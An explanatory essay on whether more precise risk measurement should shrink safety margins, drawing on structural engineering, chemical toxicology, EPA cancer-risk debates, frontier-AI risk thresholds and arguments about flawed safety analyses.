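# Does more precise risk measurement shrink safety margins?

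## What a safety margin covers and how measurement changes it

A safety margin is the gap between the danger people have estimated and the protection they provide. A bridge that can carry twice the heaviest expected traffic has one, and so does a bank whose capital exceeds its forecast losses. Part of the margin covers error in the estimate, and the rest covers dangers the estimate leaves out. Margins use steel, capital and time, so people have a sensible reason to cut them when better measurement leaves less error to cover. But because the same margin covers both, cutting it may also remove protection against dangers nobody has measured.

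Engineers often state the gap as a ratio, such as strength divided by expected load, and call it a safety factor. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) distinguishes a safety factor, which is multiplied, from a safety margin, which is added. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice its maximum expected load, while the minimum distance between two aircraft is a safety margin. Numerical safety factors are fairly recent, and the earliest use of the term in the Oxford English Dictionary is from an 1858 mechanics manual.

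Hansson also lists what a safety factor compensates for, according to standard accounts of structural mechanics: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, possible unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can use test data to estimate probabilities for the loads and the material, at least away from the extremes. The other items are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the chance that it is itself wrong. Older building codes used a single coefficient for all the uncertainties together, as Calgaro (2021) recounts in *Eurocodes reliability basics*, so engineers could not tell from the coefficient how much of the margin covered each one.

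### The terms on a drive to work

*Travel Time Reliability*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives the example of a commute that takes 20 minutes on average. A driver who wants to arrive on time 95 percent of the time should allow 28 minutes. The extra 8 minutes, which FHWA calls buffer time, are the safety margin. The equivalent safety factor is 28 divided by 20, or 1.4. The driver accepts a 5 percent chance of being late, which is the target failure probability.

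The 8 minutes come from a record of past trips. The spread in that record is the measured uncertainty: the range of possible error that the measurement method itself reports. (Strictly, the traffic varies and the record may be perfect. For someone who uses the average to predict tomorrow's trip, the variation acts as error all the same.)

Unmeasured risk is everything that could make the driver late but is missing from the record, such as a burst water main on a road that has never closed before. It also includes errors in the record itself. If the driver always stops the clock at the car park gate and forgets the three-minute walk to the office, every entry is three minutes too low. An error that is consistently in one direction is called a bias, and a thousand more entries would not reveal it. Finally, the driver might set a floor, which is a minimum margin that applies whatever the record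 shows, by always allowing at least 5 spare minutes.

### Better measurement moves two things

A traffic app that halves the spread would let the driver get the same protection from a 4-minute buffer as from the earlier 8-minute one. But the app may also show that the trip has lengthened to an average of 24 minutes. The driver then allows 24 plus 4 minutes, which is the same total as before, and leaves home at the same time even though the margin has halved.

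A smaller margin does not by itself mean less protection. Better measurement narrows the spread and also moves the central estimate up or down. The spread and the central estimate can change by different amounts. For example, FHWA reports that when Minnesota's transport department switched off the signals that meter traffic onto its motorways in a 2000 test, average travel times worsened by 22 percent and their reliability worsened by 91 percent.

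The Space Shuttle shows how much a central estimate of risk can change. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected successive estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a flight in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. In 1982, a consultancy relying on engineering judgement put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another firm, drawing more on failure data, put it at about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house assessment, in 1995, gave 1 in 131, an unpublished one in 1998 gave 1 in 234, and the full models built after the Columbia accident of 2003 gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. Changes to the Shuttle explain some of the later movement, but not the jump between 1982 and 1983, because the first major redesign came after the Challenger accident of 1986. A programme that had based its protection on the 1982 estimate would have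 needed far more after the better analysis of 1983.

Crude methods can also err on the safe side. A rough model that overestimates wind loads gives a building extra strength that no designer chose. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, calls such effects hidden safeties and argues that replacing a standard model with a more advanced one can have two counteracting effects on reliability, which code writers then have to balance. The advanced model makes the structure safer by reducing error, but it also weakens the structure by removing the unplanned extra strength.

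### A formula for the margin

A simple model makes the problem precise. Suppose the true danger equals the estimate plus two errors. One has standard deviation σm, the measured uncertainty. The other has standard deviation σu and stands for unmeasured risk. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread.) Suppose also that both errors average zero, follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are independent of each other. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add, and the margin that meets a chosen target is:

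margin = z × √(σm² + σu²)

The multiplier z depends only on the target failure probability. JCSS's *Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, gives the conversion that structural engineers use. They find the point on the bell curve that leaves the accepted probability of failure in the tail, and z is that point's distance from the centre in standard deviations. A target of 1 in 1,000 gives z = 3.09. For the driver's 1 late day in 20, z is about 1.64, so a buffer of 8 minutes implies a spread of just under 5 minutes. In engineering research, *Safety-margin-based design and redesign considering mixed epistemic model uncertainty* (2019) likewise sets the margin against error in a model at a chosen number of standard deviations of that error.

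Suppose the target is 1 in 1,000 and the unmeasured risk is σu = 5, in the same units as the danger. Better instruments then cut σm from 10 to 2 but leave σu unchanged. The effect on the margin depends on the rule used to set it.

| Rule | Margin at σm = 10 | Margin at σm = 2 | Chance of failure at σm = 10 | Chance of failure at σm = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 34.5 | 34.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 14 billion |
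| Margin reset on total uncertainty | 34.5 | 16.6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Margin reset on measured uncertainty alone | 30.9 | 6.2 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 8 |

With a fixed margin, the whole improvement goes into safety. The calculated chance of failure, 1 in 14 billion, is unreliable for reasons given below, but the chance clearly falls. Resetting the margin based on total uncertainty puts the whole improvement into savings, since the margin falls by about half and still meets the target. If the margin instead shrinks in proportion to measured uncertainty, it falls by four-fifths and the chance of failure rises more than fortyfold.

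The last rule is dangerous because it looks harmless at first. While measurement is crude, the measured error dominates the sum of squares, so leaving out σu lowers the margin only from 34.5 to 30.9, and few people would object. After measurement improves, the same omission lowers the margin from 16.6 to 6.2, because the measured error is no longer large enough to cover the unmeasured error as well.

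If σm in the example fell to zero, a margin based on total uncertainty would fall only to 15.5, which is z times σu. A margin based on measured uncertainty alone would fall to zero, and the probability of failure would be 50%, because the unmeasured error is as likely to be unfavorable as favorable.

One intermediate choice is to add a minimum margin of 15 to the rule based only on measured uncertainty. This would keep the chance of failure at about 1 in 370 after the improvement, close to where it began. Another is to use part of the gain to meet a stricter target. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends this where loads and strengths both vary by less than 10 percent, since higher reliability then takes very little effort. In the example, tightening the target to 1 in 10,000 after the improvement needs a margin of about 20. Failure would then be a tenth as likely as before, with a margin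 still some 40 percent smaller than the old one.

### The number that nobody has

All of this depends on σu, which is unknown by definition, because any uncertainty that could be measured would belong in σm. Anyone who resets a margin based on total uncertainty therefore has to guess σu, and the guess matters more as measurement improves. Suppose the rule-maker enters 5 and the true value is 10. With crude measurement, the margin of 34.5 gives a chance of failure of about 1 in 140, while with precise measurement, the margin of 16.6 gives a chance of about 1 in 19.

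A bias does similar damage, because the formula assumes that both errors average zero. If the estimate is 5 units too low without anyone noticing, and σu is 5 as assumed, the chance of failure is about 1 in 240 with the old margin and about 1 in 65 with the new one. The rule in the table meets its target only if the guess behind it is good.

One can try to estimate σu from how often past systems failed in ways their analysts had missed. Benjamin and colleagues did this for rockets and nuclear reactors. They concluded that, in complex systems with little or no operating experience, the chance of loss from unknown and underappreciated risks is typically about four times the chance from known ones, with a range from roughly equal to about ten times. They propose a margin on the probability itself. If a programme will tolerate at most a 1-in-100 chance of loss, and the hidden risk is four times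 the known risk, then the calculated risk must be below 1 in 500. The factor of four is a rough guide, because most of their data come from spaceflight and some of the ratios rest on reconstructing what a risk analysis would have shown decades earlier. It is still better than no margin, which they point out amounts to assuming that the hidden risks are small compared with the known ones.

The other doubtful assumption is that the distribution follows a bell curve. How often a margin fails depends on its extremes, where data are scarce. Hansson notes that test results on materials often cannot distinguish between two standard curves that nearly coincide in the middle but differ greatly in the tails.

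*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) tested whether measurement errors follow the normal curve, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey compared the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity with their combined reported uncertainty. If scientists report their errors correctly and the errors follow the normal curve, the difference should exceed five times the combined uncertainty in about 6 pairs in 10 million. It did so in 2 pairs in 100 in the medical data and 12 in 100 in the laboratory comparisons. The differences fitted a heavy-tailed curve, Student's t distribution, mostly with between two and three degrees of freedom (the fewer the degrees of freedom, the heavier the tails). With tails that heavy, a 1-in-1,000 target needs a multiplier between 10 and 22, compared with 3.09 for the normal curve. Heavy-tailed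 errors also cancel less when they combine, and in the most extreme case they add, so the square root in the formula understates the combined error.

In one of his smaller comparisons, Bailey split measurements of nuclear lifetimes, the time an unstable nucleus typically survives, by how precise they claimed to be. The typical disagreement was about as large as the reported uncertainties implied in the less precise half, but nearly twice as large as they implied in the more precise half. In the more precise half, the reported error had shrunk faster than the real one, as the model predicts when σm falls and σu stays the same. This result covers only one kind of quantity, and precise measurements are not always misleading. When six experienced national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, their disagreements came much closer to the bell curve.

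The example also holds σu fixed while measurement improves, which may be too pessimistic, because better measurement sometimes reveals a problem that nobody had been measuring. During the first five years of LEP, a large particle collider, nobody considered that local trains might affect its measurements. Bailey recounts that improved monitoring then showed odd variations in the accelerator's magnetic field, which investigators traced to current leaking from the railway line. They could then correct for it. Experience can also reveal hidden problems. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each hidden fault once it had appeared. A smaller margin is justified when σu falls, but a fall in σm is not evidence that σu has fallen.

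### Checking the rules against real margins

The arithmetic doesn't show whether real margins shrink when measurement improves. Margins can also shrink for unrelated reasons. Teichgräber describes how a steel shortage led Britain to cut its safety factor for reinforcing steel in 1939, from 2.0 to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war the lower figures seemed reasonable, and 1.7 became the standard for both. To attribute a smaller margin to better measurement, we need a case where a better estimate led to the cut.

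When a margin has shrunk, the size of the cut can suggest which rule it followed. A margin that shrinks in proportion to the reported error probably covers only measured uncertainty. If it also covers unmeasured risk, it should shrink more slowly and eventually stop. Written rules help too, since they may set a minimum margin or include an explicit allowance for what the method misses.

The last question is whether protection fell. The margin alone cannot answer this, because the central estimate may have risen by as much as the margin shrank. Failure rates would answer it, but failures accumulate slowly. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 350 takes thousands of cases, although a rate of 1 in 8 would be clear quickly. The model also assumes that every reading is honest, which is a strong assumption where the person measuring gains from a low result. Records from banking,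 building codes, radiotherapy and AI developers' safety rules can be used to examine these questions.

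## The case for cutting margins as measurement improves

The argument for cutting margins is that extra margin is worth paying for while a risk is poorly measured, but once measurement improves, the money could reduce larger risks elsewhere. In the example above, keeping the margin at 34.5 after the better instruments arrive, instead of reducing it to 16.6, lowers the calculated chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to almost nothing. That prevents at most one failure in a thousand cases. If the same money could halve a different risk of 1 in 50, it would prevent ten failures in a thousand cases.

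### Cautious estimates and misplaced effort

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) makes this argument about cancer regulation in the United States. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a cautious assumption at each step of a risk estimate, then gave decision makers a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed. The estimate therefore included a safety margin whose size decision makers could not see.

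The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity and that the most exposed person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. When it converted doses for mice into doses for people, it scaled by surface area instead of body weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold. Each choice may look reasonable alone, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor uses twice the expected value for each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

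Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint is that agencies exaggerate some risks more than others. If every estimate were 32 times too high, agencies could still rank the risks correctly. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and an agency overestimates A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, so the agency puts its effort into the less dangerous substance. If the two are substitutes, such as competing pesticides, banning B also increases the use of A.

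The exaggeration also tends to be largest where knowledge is poorest. In the debate over air bags, people considered a twofold difference between estimates of lives saved very large. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more, which left far more room for cautious choices. Agencies were therefore likely to control the most uncertain risks too tightly compared with well-understood ones. Better measurement would narrow the range of estimates and reduce this imbalance, if agencies updated their own estimates to match.

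Their main real-world example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol. The agency expected 150,000 fewer children with potentially hazardous lead levels and possibly 5,000 fewer deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would contain more benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate extrapolated from workers who had breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, and applied the result to the whole population. The lead estimate counted only effects that researchers had documented near current exposures, and its figure for deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Although these methods made benzene look worse relative to lead, the estimate for benzene from service stations was still fewer than four cancer cases a year, and the EPA went ahead. The two estimates were not comparable, but this did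 not lead to a worse decision.

Nichols and Zeckhauser would replace the upper bound with the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. If scientists give a 90 percent chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected value is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the upper bound and nearly twice the most likely risk. If new evidence then lowers the chance of the higher risk to 1 percent, the expected value falls to about 1.1 in 100,000. The margin above the most likely risk therefore shrinks as scientists become more certain.

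Using upper bounds can increase harm. Suppose one chemical carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, while another has a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and is otherwise harmless. Comparing upper bounds favors the first chemical, although the second has an expected risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, half as high. People who fear dying of cancer more than dying of other causes can give cancer more weight when they decide how much to spend, without changing the risk estimate.

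This remedy requires probabilities for competing theories. Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that at several critical steps nobody can judge those probabilities objectively, so they would ask several experts for subjective estimates.

### How cautious the estimates were

Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) replied to a group of such critics, mainly Anderson and Paustenbach. It also answered *The Dangers of Caution* (1986), the technical version of Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument. Finkel accepted that uneven caution distorts rankings. He also objected that if an agency always uses the animal test with the most alarming result, a company has almost no reason to pay for another test, because the new result cannot lower the estimate. This is an argument for rewarding better data with a smaller margin.

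Finkel disagreed with some critics about how exaggerated the estimates were. They had claimed that multiplying five estimates, each with a 5 percent chance of being too low, gives a product with only a 1-in-3-million chance of being too low. That figure covers only the case in which all five are too low, but a single large underestimate can outweigh four modest overestimates. For three factors with lognormal errors (errors whose logarithms follow a bell curve), Finkel put the chance at 1 in 500, whereas the critics' method gives 1 in 8,000. For five equally uncertain factors, the correct calculation gives about 1 in 8,500, so the product is still very cautious, though far less so than the critics claimed.

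This correction doesn't change Nichols and Zeckhauser's 32-fold figure, because they compared the estimate with the expected risk and their arithmetic is right for independent factors. Finkel's figures for skewed uncertainty are more relevant to it. A few very high possible values pull the average well above the middle estimate. In his example, the middle estimate is 10, the average is 36.5 and the 95th percentile is 141. The 95th percentile is about 14 times the middle estimate but less than 4 times the average, which Nichols and Zeckhauser want agencies to use.

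Finkel also disputed that every standard assumption was cautious. Agencies usually assumed that cancer risk falls in proportion to dose, which most people regarded as the most pessimistic plausible choice. For vinyl chloride, an industrial gas, extrapolating from high doses this way gave a cancer potency nine times lower than tests at low doses did, because the enzyme that turns the gas into a carcinogen reaches its limit at high doses. He also cited a comparison of 23 substances with data from both animals and people. On average, the animal tests predicted human potency fairly well, with errors in both directions. The comparison does not test the assumptions about exposure, which include several of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples.

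According to *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* in Resources, every re-evaluation proposed up to the late 1980s had lowered the risk estimate, generally by a factor of about ten. Finkel doubted that this record was representative, because the agencies relied mainly on industry for new data on particular chemicals.

One of those re-evaluations also shows how better science can hide uncertainty. In 1987, the EPA cut its potency estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 8.8, using a model of how mice and people process the chemical. The model needed 46 biological quantities, and the EPA entered a single best estimate for each. When two government scientists reran the model with a plausible range for every quantity, they found more than a 5 percent chance that the true potency was higher than the EPA's original figure, so a 95 percent upper bound would have gone up.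 The case for a smaller margin requires uncertainty to have fallen, and a more detailed model can lower the estimate without reducing the uncertainty.

Finkel proposed giving decision makers the whole distribution of possible risks and letting them choose openly how cautious to be. He warned that agencies would rank some risks wrongly even if they used central estimates for all of them.

### Calibrating a safety factor

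In reliability-based design, structural engineers choose a target failure probability, estimate how much loads and strengths vary, and calculate the safety factor that meets the target. Many codes split that factor into partial safety factors, one that multiplies the load and another that divides the strength, so that each covers the uncertainty in one quantity.

Take a steel rod that must hold a typical load of 100 kilonewtons. Suppose that load and strength both follow lognormal curves, each with a spread σ of 0.20, or roughly 20 percent. If the two vary independently, the required ratio of typical strength to typical load is:

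safety factor = exp(z × √(σ²load + σ²strength))

For a target of 1 in 1,000, z is again 3.09. The combined spread is 0.283, so the factor is 2.40 and the rod needs a typical strength of 240 kilonewtons. The steelmaker then tightens its production and tests every batch, which cuts the spread in strength to 0.10. The factor falls to 2.00, and a typical strength of 200 kilonewtons is enough. The rod can be a sixth weaker, and the calculated chance of failure is still 1 in 1,000.

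| | Strength spread 0.20 | Strength spread 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined spread | 0.283 | 0.224 |
| Partial factor for load | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| Partial factor for strength | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| Overall safety factor | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Calculated chance of failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The partial factor for strength falls sharply, while the one for load rises. Once strength varies little, a failure is most likely to come from an unusually heavy load, so the design has to allow for a heavier one. Even if the strength were known exactly, the overall factor would fall only to 1.86, because the load would still vary. (Codes usually apply their partial factors to a deliberately low strength and a deliberately high load, so the published factors are smaller than these.)

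For similar reasons, some codes allow smaller safety factors for foundation piles after load tests, and some rules let a nuclear reactor run at slightly higher power once its operator can measure that power more precisely.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes the same logic for chemicals, where a wider distribution needs a larger factor to cover the same share of cases. Because assessors rarely know the distribution exactly, the document recommends widening it to include that uncertainty, or accounting for it elsewhere in the assessment. An engineer who has tested only a few rods should likewise use a wider spread than the one measured among them.

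### Replacing a default factor with data

Toxicologists can reduce a safety margin one part at a time. To set a safe daily intake, they usually take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. The World Health Organization's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005) explains that this default divisor is the product of two factors of 10, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people.

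Each factor of 10 has two parts. One covers toxicokinetics, which is how much of the substance reaches the affected organ, and the other covers toxicodynamics, which is how strongly the organ reacts. For the step from animals to people, the default for toxicokinetics is 4.0, which leaves 2.5 for toxicodynamics:

4.0 × 2.5 × 10 = 100

When researchers have suitable data on one part, they replace that part and keep the others, so better data can call for either more protection or less. Suppose that a dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight does no harm to rats, so the default factor of 100 gives a limit of 1 milligram. If measurements show that the same dose delivers twice as much of the chemical to the human organ as to the rat's, 2 replaces the default 4.0. The total factor becomes 50 and the limit rises to 2 milligrams. If the human organ receives eight times as much, the total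 factor becomes 200 and the limit falls to 0.5 milligrams.

The default of 4.0 had to cover chemicals for which nobody knew the ratio. A measured ratio still contains some error, so entering it as exactly 2 leaves no allowance for error in that step. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* avoids this by attaching a distribution to the measured value. This distribution normally has a smaller standard deviation than the default's, so the margin shrinks to match the error that remains.

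The reductions can be large. A *Scientific Opinion of the Scientific Panel on Plant Protection Products* cites phosphates in food, for which assessors cut the safety factor from 100 to 4 based on evidence about how the additives act. Given the same result in animals, the lower factor permits a daily intake 25 times higher.

How much hidden protection such a cut removes depends on how much the default included. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, the toxicologist Renwick, who worked out how to divide the default into parts, compared a few medicines and sweeteners and judged the two factors of 10 adequate rather than worst-case. If he was right, the default included little extra protection against anything else, such as the combined effect of several chemicals, so replacing part of it with good data removes little protection.

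In EFSA's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) tell assessors to use reliable specific data whenever it is available, but they keep the general default factor of 100. They recommend that an international expert group review the basis for this factor because regulators use it worldwide.

### Risk estimates for AI

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, used similar reasoning when it let banks use their own risk models to set capital. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) apply a version of this reasoning to AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Developers of the most advanced models mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might cap how many percentage points a model may add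 to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

Other industries already have such limits. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues argue that common units would let developers hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same level of risk, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may protect much more against one than the other. This is the ranking problem that Nichols and Zeckhauser described. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a capability threshold can be too strict if it ignores likelihood, because criminals may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

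Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If the estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should play a more direct part. They do not propose weaker safeguards, but by their argument, a reliable estimate of low risk could justify releasing a model with fewer safeguards than its capabilities alone would call for. A reliable estimate could also show that a developer needs more safeguards.

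Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar position in *Risk Tiers*, after a meeting of experts in Oxford. They expect risk estimates to supplement or replace capability-based approaches as evaluation and modelling mature, and they would use systematic scenarios where the error in a numerical estimate is too large. Both papers make the change conditional on better estimates, but they are not fully independent support because Schuett is an author of both.

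### Whether the target covers every way of failing

All these examples assume that the target failure probability includes every way the system can fail. For the steel rod, 1 in 1,000 is the chance that ordinary variation makes the load exceed the strength. If a welder leaves a crack that neither distribution includes, the true chance of failure is higher, and a rod with a factor of 2.40 may hold where one with a factor of 2.00 breaks.

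Finkel found several such gaps in cancer assessments. The assessments often left out indirect exposure, such as breathing in a water pollutant that evaporates in a hot shower, which can deliver a larger dose than drinking the water. They also treated everyone as equally susceptible, though his preliminary work suggested that 5 percent of people might be about 25 times as susceptible as the average person, and 1 percent about 100 times.

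Cautious assumptions elsewhere may have made up for these gaps. Suppose an assessor overstates exposure by a factor of four but leaves out something that makes the true risk four times higher, so the two mistakes cancel. If better data are then used to correct only the exposure, the estimate falls to a quarter of the true risk, even though the exposure figure is more accurate. Finkel would therefore require anyone proposing such a correction to show that it improves the whole estimate, or at least does not make it worse.

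People who favour smaller margins can answer that assessors should name the omission and give it its own allowance. Toxicologists already add a factor for missing studies, separate from the 100. Shower exposure can also be measured once somebody thinks of it. Some omissions give no reason to keep a margin because the margin would not protect against them. If a worker forgets the bolt that holds a rod, for example, making the rod thicker does not help. The difficulty remains for hazards that the extra margin would have stopped but that nobody has identified well enough to quantify.

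For AI, the list of known pathways to harm is incomplete. Koessler and colleagues say that a risk model should ideally contain every pathway, but that building such a model is extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses. They accept that early models may cover only a few main scenarios. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to create "unknown unknown" risks that people don't yet anticipate. An estimate could therefore become precise for the scenarios it includes while the total risk stayed unknown. If a developer then removed a general safeguard, such as a limit on who can use the AI system, because those scenarios looked unlikely, it would also lose protection against the scenarios the estimate left out.

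## The case for keeping margins against what is not measured

Because risk calculations have gaps like these, several philosophers and engineers want to keep part of the margin even where the calculation shows no need for it. They think a better estimate can justify a smaller margin against errors in the quantities it covers, but not less protection against anything else.

### Dangers without a probability

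The argument starts from a distinction in decision theory between risk and uncertainty. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and under uncertainty when they don't know the probabilities or can't even list the possible outcomes. Hansson says that almost all real decisions involve uncertainty, and that treating them as decisions under risk simplifies the problem.

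In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sort 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves such as extra strength, designs that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. They argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain these practices. The thesis *Safety and decision-making* goes further and concludes that defining safety as only risk reduction cannot fully account for several of them.

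Sweden's plan for nuclear waste is one of Hansson's examples. Engineers would seal the waste in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury everything deep in rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment, which lists possible accidents and adds up their probabilities, the plan has more barriers than it needs. But if the copper failed for a reason that the assessment omits, the clay and rock would still hold the waste.

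Safety factors do a similar job. In his encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Hansson classes unexpected loads and weak material as variability, and the other items on his list as "genuine" uncertainty. In the earlier example, testing every batch of steel reduced only the variability, but the weaker rod had less spare strength against everything on the list.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic assessment and safety factors. Probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but in most applications it can't provide an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* takes the opposing view that the probability of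 failure is the only rational measure of safety and should replace the conventional concept.

Much of this dispute is about whether a probability must be based on data. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the Bayesian ideal, in which a rational person assigns a definite probability to every statement about the world. A Bayesian engineer would therefore assign one to "this rod can fail in a way nobody knows about" and include it in the calculation. According to *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014), the Bayesian methods that structural engineers use should in principle cover every uncertainty, but in practice engineers also rely on quality assurance and robust design.

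Safety factors are also practical. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes them as a way to reach decisions from incomplete data, and suggests that people use them partly for their simplicity and partly because they can't or won't wait for more evidence. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, made a related case for simple bank rules. A simple rule only has to do better than a calculation that leaves too much out.

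### When the safety argument may be wrong

The case for keeping margins can also use probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) starts from the fact that a scientific risk estimate assumes the argument behind it is sound. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that is the chance assuming the report contains no serious mistake.

Harm can happen in two ways that exclude each other: either the argument is sound and harm occurs anyway, or the argument is flawed and harm occurs. The probability of each is the chance of that state of the argument multiplied by the chance of harm in that state. Adding the two gives:

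P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". The published estimate supplies only P(harm | sound).

Suppose the estimate is 1 in a million, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of harm is 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The first term is just under 1 in a million, and the second is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the estimate. The table varies the estimate and keeps the two assumptions about flaws fixed.

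| Estimate if the argument is sound | Total chance of harm | Share of the total from a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a million | 1,009 in a million | 1% |
| 100 in a million | 110 in a million | 9% |
| 10 in a million | 20 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 91% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 99.99% |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, but it makes up nearly all of the total for very small ones, so refining the estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion lowers the real risk by only about a tenth.

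A flaw could make the true risk lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning would lower an estimate of near-certain disaster.

The formula also shows that cutting a margin can raise the total risk even if the calculated risk ends up unchanged. Suppose better analysis lowers the estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, and a designer then thins the structure until the estimate is back at 1 in a million. The thinner structure has less spare strength if the analysis is wrong, so the chance of harm given a flaw might rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The total risk would then be about 51 in a million, compared with 11 in a million at the start.

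This result holds only if the better analysis leaves the chance of a flaw unchanged. If the analysis also uncovered mistakes and cut that chance to 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 6 in a million, and the thinner structure would be safer than the original. So the case for keeping the margin is weaker where better measurement also tests the theory behind the estimate.

### How often safety arguments are flawed

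Ord and colleagues sort the possible flaws in an argument by whether they lie in the background theory, the model built from it, or the calculation. The argument is sound only if all three hold. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 3 in 1,000.

A risk estimate can be wrong because of an error in the theory, the model or the calculation, and there are historical examples of each. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the planet. Better temperature readings would have narrowed the range around a wrong answer. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got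 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues cite research on retracted biomedical papers to estimate how often papers are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Because many flawed papers are never retracted, Ord and colleagues treat this estimated rate as a lower bound on serious flaws. The rate is only a loose guide to safety assessments, because error rates differ between fields and an error may not change a paper's conclusion about risk.

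Their closest case is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American particle accelerator. Some people feared that it could create "strange matter", which would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing a flaw. For the risk from a flawed argument to stay below the published estimate, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

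The argument did contain a flaw. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, despite constant bombardment by cosmic rays, as evidence that such collisions are harmless. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so their survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. The episode shows that experts can miss a serious gap in an important safety argument. But it gives no reason to think that disaster is likely when they do, since the corrected argument still supported the conclusion that the accelerator was safe.

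The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme example of the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference, put the probability that a black hole made there would cause a disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the argument behind that figure had a 1-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument left a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total probability would still be 1 in 10¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times the quoted figure.

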